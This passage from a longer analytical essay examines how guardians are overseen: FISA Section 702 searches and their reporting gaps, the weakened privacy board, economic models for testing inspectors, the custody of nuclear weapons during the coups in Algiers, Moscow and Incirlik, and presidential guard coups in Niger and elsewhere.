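The largest current dispute concerns Section 702, a part of FISA that Congress added in 2008. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court instead approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies keep the American's messages too, and FBI agents can search for them without a warrant.

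The surveillance court found that agents had often broken the rules for these searches. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, cites an April 2022 court opinion that put the number of improper searches at more than 278,000. Agents had looked up people arrested at protests over the killing of George Floyd, suspects in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

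The official figures have since improved. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which supports the law, cites a privacy board's staff report that put compliance with the latest search rules at 98.5 per cent. The staff attributed the fall in searches to the reforms and worried that agents might now be avoiding searches they should make.

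Those figures cover only what the FBI recorded as a search. Analysts had also been using a filter that narrowed the results of a broad search to particular people, including Americans, without logging this as a separate search. In March 2026 the court objected to such filters but approved another year of surveillance, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The government has not published the ruling, although its own deadline for considering release passed in September. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that unlogged searches escaped both the audits and the annual count.

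The Justice Department now treats use of the filter as a search and requires agents to record it, so this gap may have closed. The fall from 119,383 is also too large for the filter to explain easily. Still, the agency gave its overseers in Congress a reassuring number that left out part of what the agency was doing.

Congress has one strong means of control over Section 702, the expiry date it has put into every version of the law. The law lapsed for the first time on 12 June 2026, more or less by accident. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026) report in *FISA* that the two parties were close to another short extension when Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official with no demonstrated national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats then withdrew their support, and some Republicans voted against the extension because it did not require warrants.

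Collection continued under existing approvals, which the law keeps valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this will happen on 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over messages or risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence after Pulte, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

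England's Mutiny Acts gave an unwilling Parliament much quicker leverage, because a king who let one lapse immediately lost his power to discipline soldiers. The American grace period protects the country from a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also lets the government wait nine months before facing any pressure. In June the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap the lapse would leave.

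The administration wants a renewal before a Democratic majority takes over in January, and its supporters hope to attach one to the annual defence bill. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes Jim Himes, the Democrat who will then lead the House Intelligence Committee, urging Republicans to "get this thing done". He has warned them that the next Congress would demand a very different law. Wyden, who sits on the Senate committee, wants a warrant requirement. Both men see secret evidence that the public cannot, and they have drawn opposite conclusions from it, so voters cannot simply defer to them.

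Supporters of the current rules say that a warrant requirement would slow urgent work and that judges have approved bad applications before. The FBI obtained court orders against Carter Page, a former Trump adviser, using applications that contained seventeen significant errors and omissions. Locke Step argues that investigators could count those errors only because an agent had sworn to a written application. A search under Section 702 leaves only a log entry, and filtered searches left no log entry.

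### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose staff vouched for the FBI, has lost much of its power. Congress created it after the attacks of September 2001 to check that measures against terrorism respect people's rights. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Hendrix (2025), in *Watching the Watchers*, quotes her saying that the staff would continue their work. But the board cannot formally open new projects with fewer than three members.

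Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton, who had once presided over the surveillance court, ordered their reinstatement in May 2025, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). An appeals court suspended his order. The two men argued that their removal stopped the board from doing its legal duty, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) noted that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and had temporarily let the dismissals stand.

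In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 91-year-old precedent and held that presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies without cause (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). LeBlanc and Felten are still contesting their dismissal from the privacy board. Their lawyer told the appeals court in November that Congress had moved the board out of the president's executive office to make it independent (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). If they lose, a president will be able to dismiss board members because he dislikes their findings about his security services.

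### Testing the inspector

An inspector may also be idle or corrupt without anyone pressuring him. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010), the economist David Rahman looks for a way to keep an inspector honest when nobody else can see what he sees. Rahman imagines a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to count the till every night and report any shortage. Counting takes effort, and Ann is too busy to check.

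In 1937, NKVD officers had to produce enemies, which gave them a reason to report people without investigating. Similarly, a stock clerk who is paid for each shortage he reports will report shortages without counting. If he is paid for reporting that all is well, he will always report that. A flat wage removes his reason to lie, but it doesn't give him a reason to count.

Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till herself on some nights without telling Bob. She then knows the right answer on those nights and pays him only if his report matches what she did. Suppose that counting costs Bob effort worth $10 and that Ann takes money on one night in ten. She pays him $110 if he reports a shortage on a night when she took money, $12 if he reports no shortage on a night when she did not, and nothing if his report is wrong. His nightly averages are:

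| What Bob does | Pay | Effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and tells the truth | $21.80 | $10 | $11.80 |
| Always reports a shortage | $11.00 | $0 | $11.00 |
| Always reports no shortage | $10.80 | $0 | $10.80 |

Bob does best by counting. He cannot tell a shortage caused by an employee's theft from one of Ann's, so he has reason to report both. This simple contract pays him nothing for catching the real thief because, under the model's assumptions, employees who expect him to count will not steal.

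The rarer the tests, the larger the prize must be. If Ann took money on only one night in a hundred, Bob would need more than $1,000 for reporting it, or he would stop counting and always say that the till was fine. Ann must also keep secret when she takes money, because an employee who knew could tell Bob, and both could then stop working. Rahman acknowledges that his scheme is vulnerable to this kind of collusion, though he suggests ways to reduce it in some settings.

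*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, each guardian watches the next, none has ethical motives, and neighbours can bribe each other to overlook offences. If rewards and punishments are limited, nobody can guard the guardians. The assumption about ethics matters a great deal because Hurwicz relied on a few people who would refuse bribes, and the FBI's critics have relied on people willing to risk prison.

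Rahman points out that many organisations already use such tests. Airport managers project false images of bombs onto X-ray screens, and police departments have dropped wallets full of marked money near officers on patrol. A surveillance court could similarly plant improper searches in the FBI's logs and see whether the auditors reported them. That would test the auditors' honesty and diligence, but only on the records they receive, and the filtered searches were never in the logs.

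Whoever tests a security service must also want the truth and have access to the service's systems. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learns of violations mostly from the government's own reports, and it has no investigators who could search the FBI's systems independently. A president could order such tests at any time, but the FBI would then be working for the president.

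## Custody of nuclear weapons since 1945

Overseers of a security service usually discover abuses after they happen. With nuclear weapons that would be too late, so the states that own them have tried to make misuse physically difficult. Nuclear arsenals are also the only protective forces so far that can act anywhere on Earth. Soldiers have looked after these weapons for most of the past eighty years, and none is known to have fired one without orders or used one to seize a government.

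### Always and never

Peter Feaver, the political scientist who also framed the problem of keeping armies strong but obedient, calls the central difficulty of nuclear custody the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the lawful authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Feaver (2017) warned a Senate committee that there are no simple solutions, because every fix may have side effects that appear only in use. A coded lock, for example, stops a rogue officer but also stops a loyal one if an enemy strike kills the people who hold the code.

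Feaver distinguishes between assertive and delegative control of nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders deny the officers who hold the weapons the means to use them, by withholding codes or storing parts separately. Under delegative control, commanders have everything they need to fire. A government that fears its own officers will prefer assertive control, and one that fears a surprise attack will lean towards delegative control.

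China's system is strongly assertive. A separate organisation stores most of the warheads centrally and lends small numbers to the missile units. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), a collection of case studies, traces this arrangement partly to the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s, when rival factions fought inside the weapons programme. The drawback is that a first strike could destroy the warheads in storage. The United States of the 1950s was more delegative. Its air defence command could fire nuclear weapons in combat without the president's specific approval, and most of its nuclear-armed interceptors were flown by one person.

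Pakistan reportedly keeps warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, which protects them from thieves but leaves them exposed to an Indian attack. Moving assembled weapons around the country during a crisis would make them harder for India to destroy but easier to steal.

### Civilian custody, the two-person rule and coded locks

The first American safeguard was civilian custody of the bombs, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave to a new body, the Atomic Energy Commission. When the armed forces asked for custody in 1948, President Truman refused. According to his defence secretary's diary, he did not want a dashing lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one.

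Early bombs had a removable core of uranium or plutonium, and without it a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. By keeping the cores, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission prevented a bomber commander from starting a nuclear war on his own. But it could not have stopped the army as a whole, because soldiers guarded the storage sites.

Civilian custody ended gradually. Truman released nine cores to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War, and Eisenhower released many more so that bombers could respond faster. By the late 1950s designers were sealing the core inside the weapon, so whoever had custody of the weapon also had the core. Johnson transferred the remaining finished weapons to the military in 1967.

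The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to recognise a wrong act by the other. In an American missile control centre, two officers must turn keys at the same moment to launch, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The crew of a second control centre normally has to agree as well.

The two-person rule stops a lone officer who is mad, bribed or fanatical from launching a weapon. If one officer in a thousand would launch without orders, and partners were paired at random and decided independently, both members would be willing in only one pair in a million. But officers who share a grievance or a rebellious commander may well act together, as the Praetorians did once one of them had struck Pertinax. The rule also does not stop two conscientious officers from carrying out a terrible order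 that reaches them through the proper channels.

Worries about allies led to coded locks, known as permissive action links. In 1960 a congressional committee visited bases in Europe where American weapons were ready for use by NATO forces. It found that protection against theft or unauthorised use consisted of a single eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The lock prevents anyone from arming the weapon without a code, which the people holding the weapon do not normally have. Later models disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

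A coded lock on a nuclear weapon protects against use by anyone who has the weapon but not the code, including an allied pilot, a thief or a mutinous American unit. They could still carry the weapon away, and with enough time and expertise they might bypass the lock or reuse the nuclear material.

The collapse of the Soviet Union gives some idea of how long a lock can keep those holding a nuclear weapon from using it. In 1992 and 1993, the units guarding nuclear weapons at two air bases in Ukraine swore allegiance to the new Ukrainian state, which then had the weapons but not the codes to unlock them. Russian experts thought Ukraine could take operational control within nine months. This was long enough for diplomacy, and the last weapons had gone to Russia by 1996.

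Coded locks on nuclear weapons spread slowly. About half the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combinations in the early 1980s. The US Strategic Air Command reportedly bypassed the normal launch codes for its long-range missiles until 1977. American missile submarines could fire without any outside input until the early 1990s, and Sokolski and Tertrais reported in 2013 that British ones still could. A submarine that needs a code from its government may be unable to fire if that government has been destroyed, so navies have put more weight on ensuring that weapons can be fired when ordered than on preventing unauthorized launches.

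### The Algiers putsch, April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, French generals began a coup in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. Scientists were then preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, in the Sahara about a thousand miles to the south.

According to a document that the French Atomic Energy Commission gave to Tertrais, the test was due on or after 24 April, but the technicians needed more time and moved it to 1 May. On 23 April, with the coup under way, officials ordered them to detonate the device on or after the 24th. It exploded just after six in the morning on 25 April. Estimates of its yield range from 0.7 to 1.2 kilotons, compared with a forecast of 6 to 18.

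Historians depend on memoirs and later interviews for the rest. The physicist Yves Rocard wrote that General Maurice Challe, one of the coup's leaders, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test, and asked him not to explode his "little bomb" but to keep it for the rebels. Thiry gave a vague answer. Some witnesses thought he sided with Challe at first, though he also had a good reason to wait because of the wind. Nobody was sure of the loyalty of the troops at the site. The engineers sent the official armed convoy to the test tower without the nuclear assembly, which one of them drove there in his small Citroën.

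An early account held that de Gaulle exploded the device to keep it from the rebels. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert, later dismissed the story as a rumour. Tertrais takes a position between the two. Three men who had worked with de Gaulle said he wanted to show who was in charge, and a president who feared its imminent capture would probably have ordered the device destroyed at once. But Thiry's decision to go ahead in bad weather suggests that people at Reggan were worried about losing it.

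The rebels could not have used the device quickly. Assembling it required machinery in the test tower, and it was not designed to be carried to a target. They had made no plan to capture it and gave up the coup about four hours before the explosion. Tertrais concludes that the device was never really in danger. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, in the same volume, reply that its fate still depended on Thiry, who had considered the rebels' request. They have a point, since there was no coded lock or civilian custodian to stop him from handing over the device if he had joined Challe. Although the rebels would not have had a usable bomb, they would have gained a symbol and perhaps a bargaining chip.

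### The Soviet briefcases, August 1991

Gorbachev's briefcase, known as the *Cheget*, contained a terminal for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff had similar briefcases, and both supported the coup against Gorbachev. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates the testimony that the duty officers later gave to prosecutors.

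At 4.32 p.m. on 18 August 1991, the team that looked after President Gorbachev's nuclear command terminal lost contact with Moscow on all the equipment in their room, about a hundred metres from his holiday house. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the coup plotters, told the team's senior officer that this was as it should be and would last twenty-four hours. In Moscow the next morning, a duty officer reported that a rock slide had damaged the cable. That evening the team flew to the capital with the terminal, whose memory had been erased. Gorbachev had no control of the arsenal for about three days.

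It is much less certain what the plotters could do with the arsenal. Nikolai Sokov, writing in Sokolski and Tertrais, thinks that once the president's terminal went silent, the holders of the other two gained the power to raise the alert and, if the warning system reported an attack, to order retaliation. He cites a submarine commander who says that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert on 19 August. A former navigator told him that crews at an air base near Khabarovsk loaded nuclear weapons and received envelopes containing arming codes.

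In Tsypkin's nearly opposite account, the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block the plotters' orders, and operators in Moscow switched off the other two briefcases. The colonel in charge of the president's terminal testified that disconnecting it disabled the whole command system. Both accounts could be partly right, because commanders might have raised the alert through ordinary military orders. Sokov's evidence for the alert is specific but comes from only two men, and the nuclear side of the coup remains largely secret.

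Neither account shows that anyone planned to fire. Sokov infers that the alert was a warning to the West not to interfere. Both accounts suggest that the briefcase let Gorbachev give permission but did not necessarily prevent the generals from acting without his permission. Tsypkin cites a senior Soviet official who said that the general staff could retaliate without the president. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button*, chief prosecutor Valentin Stepankov concluded that the generals and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces.

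Boris Yeltsin responded by taking the president's bodyguards and communications away from the KGB's successors. As far as Sokov and Tsypkin know, he left the nuclear command system itself unchanged.

### Incirlik, July 2016

Some Turkish military officers tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan on 15 July 2016. Incirlik, a Turkish air base that American forces share, held about fifty American B61 nuclear bombs, according to unofficial estimates. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) reports that after the coup failed, the government arrested several senior officers from the base and cut its power for nearly a week. WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017) reports that the base ran on generators during the outage and that its Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, was among those arrested.

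The Turkish government said that some plotters in the 2016 coup attempt were based at Incirlik and had flown aircraft from it, according to The Guardian's *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile* (2016). There is no public evidence that any of them tried to reach the US nuclear bombs there, which were stored in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals, estimated that about 130 Americans were at the base solely to defend the bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016).

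A large Turkish force could probably have overwhelmed 130 guards. It would then have held heavy bombs without their codes and faced an angry American government. Kennedy ordered the locks for this kind of danger, but nobody put them to the test. The elected government, not the plotters, cut the power, so the guards also had to cope with measures taken by the winning side. Kristensen writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent* that rumours the United States then moved the bombs elsewhere were wrong.

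### The person with the codes

Locks and paired officers restrain the people who hold the weapons, but an American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting advisers or getting anyone else's consent. The president identifies himself to a military command centre with codes from a card, and the centre sends a coded order to the crews. The crews check that the order is authentic, which means only that it came from the president through the proper channels. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) observes that the two-person rule is common throughout the chain of command, but that several nuclear states concentrate legal authority at the top.

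The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a check on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman learned that another bomb would soon be ready and barred the army from using it without his express permission. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* notes that some might call the present system maximum civilian control. The system strongly protects against the military seizing control of the weapons, but provides almost no protection against a president misusing them.

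In the summer of 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed over Watergate, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly tried to add a check on Nixon's power to order a nuclear strike. That August, newspapers reported that he and the military chiefs had watched for orders outside the normal chain of command. Later accounts say that he also told commanders to consult him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon. No written instruction has been found, and it is unclear whether any message reached the officers who would have carried out a launch.

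If Schlesinger did this, he gave himself a veto that the law did not give him. Many people would be glad that he did, but a less scrupulous secretary could use the same method to disarm a president during a real attack. It was also unreliable, since the commanders might have ignored him and obeyed the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) lists fragile norms among the problems of American launch authority.

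Legally requiring a second person's consent would be more dependable. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before any first use of nuclear weapons, the defence secretary should certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is lawful. Others would require the agreement of the vice-president or the leaders of Congress. Supporters say that a president who wants to strike first usually has time to consult others, and that it is strange to let one person order a strike when it takes two to launch the missiles.

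Opponents of requiring a second person to approve a nuclear launch argue that there may not be time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less, so a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack. The second person may be dead or out of contact, and an enemy could deliberately cause either. Allies that rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first might also trust that threat less if a second person could block it.

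If a second vote were required only for first use, the objection about time would apply only when a president believed that an enemy was about to launch. That exception is serious, because a president determined to strike could claim it, but he would have to make the claim to someone who could refuse, which he does not have to do now.

The choice of second voter matters too. A president can dismiss a defence secretary or an attorney general, so their certificates might be as weak a check as the signatures Hindenburg needed from chancellors he had appointed. He cannot dismiss the vice-president or the speaker of the House, but they are harder to reach and may know little about the crisis. Russia may have had a form of second vote in 1992, when Time's *Where Is the Football* reported that Yeltsin's briefcase worked only together with the defence minister's. Later accounts conflict, and most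 informed sources cited by Sokolski and Tertrais say that any one of the three Russian briefcases is enough.

### How much the record proves

The destructiveness of nuclear weapons may have done as much as the locks on them to prevent a nuclear coup. A Praetorian could kill an emperor with a sword without damaging the palace, but a nuclear bomb would destroy the capital that the plotters wanted to rule. It is therefore useful to them mainly as a threat or a symbol. The generals in Algiers treated the French device as an afterthought, and the Soviet plotters needed Gorbachev's signature more than they needed control of his missiles.

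Officers can also benefit from nuclear weapons without firing them, a form of extraction that coded locks do not prevent. In Pakistan, the president kept the nuclear programme's secret files from two elected prime ministers and passed them to the army in 1993. Tertrais writes that control of the weapons reinforced the Pakistani army's primacy over civilians.

Few crises have seriously tested the custody of nuclear weapons. Of nine countries that built them, excluding Israel, Tertrais counts four where political crises affected nuclear security or control. If Algiers, Moscow and Incirlik were three independent trials, each with the same chance that someone would use a weapon without authority, that chance could be as high as 63 per cent and still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with no such use in any of the three, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. It would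 take about thirty such crises without unauthorized use to bring that upper limit below 10 per cent.

The three crises were also very different, so even this calculation is generous. One involved an experimental device, one a superpower's whole arsenal, and one an ally's bombs that nobody is known to have approached. Other cases may still be secret. An anonymous participant told Sokov that in January 1990 a Soviet bomber captain near Baku had fired his cannon along the runway to scatter a crowd, so that he could fly nuclear weapons out of Azerbaijan.

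The record looks worse if failure means losing lawful control rather than an unauthorised explosion. By that definition the Soviet system failed in 1991, when the president lost his role in controlling the weapons for three days. There is some evidence that the locks and procedures work, especially from Ukraine, which possessed weapons but could not use them immediately because it lacked the codes.

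There is no comparable evidence about a head of state. A study in The Republic of Agora (2025) finds that American presidents were horrified by plans for total nuclear war and looked for smaller options. They consulted advisers but did not always follow their advice. No president since Truman is known to have ordered a nuclear attack, so nobody knows whether officers would stop one they thought was wrong.

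## Presidential guards and rival forces since 1950

A few hundred soldiers inside the palace gates may be enough to carry out a coup, and a presidential guard is stationed there every day. In July 2023, Niger's presidential guard overthrew the president it protected, Mohamed Bazoum. Two years earlier, under the same commander, it had helped stop a coup that would have kept him from taking office.

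### Niger's guard, 2021 to 2023

General Abdourahamane Tchiani had commanded the guard since 2011, when Mahamadou Issoufou became president. Issoufou stepped down after two terms, and his protégé Bazoum won the election to succeed him. Soldiers attacked the presidential palace on 31 March 2021, two days before the handover, and Tchiani's men drove them off. The handover was Niger's first transfer of power between elected presidents since independence, and Bazoum kept Tchiani as commander of the guard.

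Reuters later interviewed fifteen Nigerien security officials, politicians and Western officials about how the two men fell out. According to the resulting account, VOA's *Analysts*, Bazoum wanted to escape his predecessor's shadow. He dismissed the army's chief of staff, Salifou Mody, and pursued some of Issoufou's protégés for corruption. He also shrank the presidential guard and began to scrutinise its budget. ADF Magazine's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) says he cut the guard from 2,000 men to about 700, and cites multiple reports that he planned to force Tchiani into retirement within days.

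Tchiani sounded out a few commanders to make sure the rest of the armed forces would not oppose him. He then waited until large numbers of troops had left the capital, Niamey, for Independence Day celebrations in Diffa, a twenty-hour drive away.

Bazoum lived inside the guard's compound. On the morning of 26 July he was about to leave for his office when he noticed soldiers around the house. He hurried to a safe room with secure communications and waited several hours for a rescue. When nobody came, he went back to his family.

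Other forces could have tried to free him. Around noon the presidency announced online that the army and the National Guard, a separate force, were ready to attack the mineers. National Guard troops took up positions around the compound, and several hundred of Bazoum's supporters marched towards the palace. But Tchiani had sent Mody to win over the other services. At about 9 p.m. a colonel announced on television that Bazoum had lost power. Nine officers from almost every branch of the security forces stood beside him, including the National Guard's second-in-command. The army command sided with the coup the next day, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between forces, and the National Guard gave up its siege. Tchiani stayed out of sight until 28 July, after the other commanders had publicly joined him.

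Most of Reuters's sources are anonymous, and Bazoum's allies had reason to present the coup as one man's fight to keep his job. Tchiani said he had acted because the government was failing to deal with the country's security problems. Many people in Niamey suspected Issoufou, who stayed silent for four days. A person close to him said he had been trying to mediate, and pointed out that the junta had arrested his son. Tchiani may have had more than one motive, but the reported plan to retire him explains the timing better than a jihadist insurgency that had gone on for years.

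President Bazoum of Niger had cut his guard enough to alarm its commander but left it armed. Septimius Severus had dismissed the Praetorians in a single day, whereas Bazoum weakened his guard over months while he slept in its barracks. The guard's seven hundred men could not have beaten Niger's army in a battle, but they held the president, and an attack on them might have killed him.

### Guard coups in Burkina Faso, Guinea and Gabon

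The September 2015 coup in Burkina Faso also followed a threat to the guard's existence. A reform commission recommended dissolving the presidential guard, which had about 1,300 men, and two days later its soldiers seized the interim president and prime minister. This time the army was willing to fight, and units from the provinces marched on the capital. The coup collapsed within about a week, and the restored government disbanded the guard.

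In Guinea, President Alpha Condé created an elite special forces unit and chose Mamady Doumbouya to lead it. Doumbouya overthrew him in September 2021. In Gabon, Brice Oligui Nguema, who commanded the Republican Guard, deposed his cousin Ali Bongo in August 2023, soon after officials declared Bongo the winner of a disputed election. Crowds celebrated in the capital, since the Bongo family had ruled for more than fifty years. A guard can betray a president whom much of the population wants gone, though Gabon's guard had helped keep the family in power until then.

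### The mutiny of August 2026

Once he ruled Niger, Tchiani needed protection from soldiers himself. Around midnight on 28 August 2026, gunfire broke out at Niamey's main airport, where mutineers had taken other soldiers hostage at Air Base 101. Some mutineers also fought near the presidential palace. Asadu (2026), in *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*, reports that soldiers deployed against jihadists led the mutiny, and that they resented poor rations, poor equipment and the mass killing of soldiers over the previous year.

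Front-line troops also had grievances about pay and treatment. *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military* (Cascais and Barry, 2026) cites one expert's estimate that most soldiers earn less than €150 a month, on which many support six or more relatives. Another expert thought the presidential guard's better treatment had contributed to the uprising.

Tchiani sent the guard to retake the air base. Wassim Nasr, a researcher at the Soufan Center, told Asadu that the mutineers outnumbered the guard and that it was unclear who was in control until Russian troops intervened with ground and air support. The Russians belonged to the Africa Corps, which has taken over much of the Wagner mercenary group's work and has 200 to 300 people in Niger. By late Saturday the government's forces had killed or arrested dozens of soldiers, and state television showed some of the prisoners.

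Russia's ambassador, who had an interest in promoting the Africa Corps, gave it much of the credit. Cascais and Barry also think its help was probably decisive for the speed of the victory, but according to their information from Niamey, the presidential guard and other loyal units did a large share of the fighting. Four Algerian fighter jets arrived on Sunday, after the fighting had ended.

Tchiani had the same difficulty as many rulers who rely on a favoured guard. The privileges that helped keep it loyal angered the rest of the army, and the guard was too small to defeat the army alone. Nasr observed that a foreign force can more easily "go full-blown on repression" because its soldiers are not firing on their own comrades. Foreign troops also take orders from their own governments. France and the United States had more than 2,000 troops in Niger in 2023 but did not use them to rescue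 Bazoum. Moscow chose to rescue Tchiani in 2026, but he cannot count on its help again if Russian interests change.

### Why an enemy might keep a general loyal

Niger was fighting a serious insurgency in 2023, which should have made a coup less attractive if, as McMahon and Slantchev argue, a successful plotter inherits the state's enemies. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this deterrent works. Suppose a loyal general's position is worth 1 to him and ruling the country is worth 5. A coup succeeds half the time and leaves him with nothing if it fails, and attempting one subtracts 1 from his total either way.

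With no enemy, the coup is worth half of 5, minus the 1 he loses by attempting it, or 1.5. Loyalty is worth only 1, so he rebels. If the army also faces an enemy it has an even chance of beating, whoever is in charge, loyalty is worth 0.5, because he enjoys his position only if the state survives. The coup is worth 0.25, because he must win both the coup and the fight against the enemy to enjoy ruling, and he still loses the full 1 by trying, so he stays loyal. With these numbers, he would rebel only if he put the chance of beating the enemy above two-thirds.

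In this example, the fixed cost of the coup deters the general. McMahon and Slantchev assume that the army fights the enemy equally well before and after a coup, but a real coup may split the army or frighten off allies. Suppose the fixed cost were zero, but the state's probability of surviving the enemy were 0.9 if the army stayed loyal and only 0.3 after a takeover. The coup would then be worth 0.75 and loyalty 0.9, so the general would again have reason to stay loyal. Mali's experience suggests that a coup can weaken a state's defence in this way. Officers overthrew its president in March 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion, and within two weeks the army had lost the three main towns of the north.

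In the full model, ruling is worth 1, the general's present position is worth *b*, and a coup costs him *c*. The army's strength *S* is its resources multiplied by the general's competence. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1 and the enemy has a strength of *T*. A coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), and the army beats the enemy with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). The general stays loyal when

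*S*/(*S* + *T*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − *b*] ≤ *c*

The left side is the general's average gain from a coup, before subtracting what he loses by staging it. A stronger enemy reduces this gain, and a stronger army increases it. Treating the general better raises *b*, which also reduces the gain.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups never happen when the ruler and the army both know how dangerous the enemy is (*T*), because the ruler can always keep the army just weak enough to be loyal. That army may be weaker than the country needs. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the ruler should still appoint the ablest general available but give him fewer resources, because troops cost money and competence does not. Many other scholars think that frightened dictators prefer mediocre commanders.

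### What happens when the ruler misjudges the threat

Generals usually know more about an enemy than their rulers do, since studying enemies is part of their work. The values McMahon and Slantchev use for their graphs (*b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30) make it possible to calculate how much a ruler loses by misjudging the enemy. The enemy has a strength of either 1 or 4. If the ruler were certain that it was 4, the best army to build, given its cost, would have a strength of 4. If the ruler were certain that it was 1, the best army would have a strength of 3, but its general would rebel, so the ruler would stop at 2.19.

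| Army's strength | Enemy's real strength | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.13 | General is loyal and wins 50% of the time |
| 4 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.20 | General attempts a coup |
| 2.19 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | General is loyal and wins 69% of the time |
| 2.19 | 4 | −0.06 | 0.09 | General is loyal and wins 35% of the time |

Rulers risk a coup if they overestimate the enemy, while underestimating it leaves them with a loyal army that will probably lose. A ruler who is uncertain but thinks the enemy is probably strong does best to build an army slightly smaller than ideal, which may leave the country underdefended and the ruler still at risk of a coup.

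Some evidence fits this account. McMahon and Slantchev cite a study by Piplani and Talmadge that found fewer coups during wars between states, and one by Arbatli and Arbatli that found fewer during international crises. War gives rulers and generals plenty of evidence about the enemy, so they should disagree less. But coups may also be rarer because soldiers at the front have fewer chances to plot and a crisis can rally support for the government. Nobody has measured the disagreement itself across many countries, so these findings cannot show which explanation is right.

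The recent coups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, fit the model less well. Soldiers in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger rebelled while jihadists were gaining ground, and many complained that their governments took the threat too lightly. In the model, soldiers rebel when the enemy is weaker than the ruler believes, but these soldiers thought it was stronger. They may have hoped new leaders would fight better, which the model rules out by keeping the army's strength the same after a coup.

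The model also fixes the value of the general's position before he decides what to do, but Tchiani apparently expected to lose his. In the simplified case with an enemy, a general facing certain dismissal gets nothing by staying loyal, so even a coup worth 0.25 is an improvement. Cutting an army's resources makes the ruler safer in the model, but in Niger the cuts also gave the commander reason to fear he might be next. Tchiani's guard protected the palace in Niamey while other soldiers did most of the fighting against the jihadists, so he bore less of the risk that is supposed to deter a general from a coup.

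### Betrayal by standing aside

A general in McMahon and Slantchev's model either attacks the ruler or fights the enemy. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can also betray a dictator by declining to fight a popular uprising or rebellion. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. A capable army often survives regime change intact because the new rulers need it, so its officers have little reason to risk their lives for the old rulers.

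In the simplified case, loyalty against an enemy was worth 0.5 and a coup 0.25. If the general expects the new government to keep him in a post worth 0.8, he does best by staying in barracks. A stronger opposition makes this more attractive, because it lowers the value of loyalty without changing his prospects under the next government. This reverses McMahon and Slantchev's prediction for any enemy whose rule the officers could accept.

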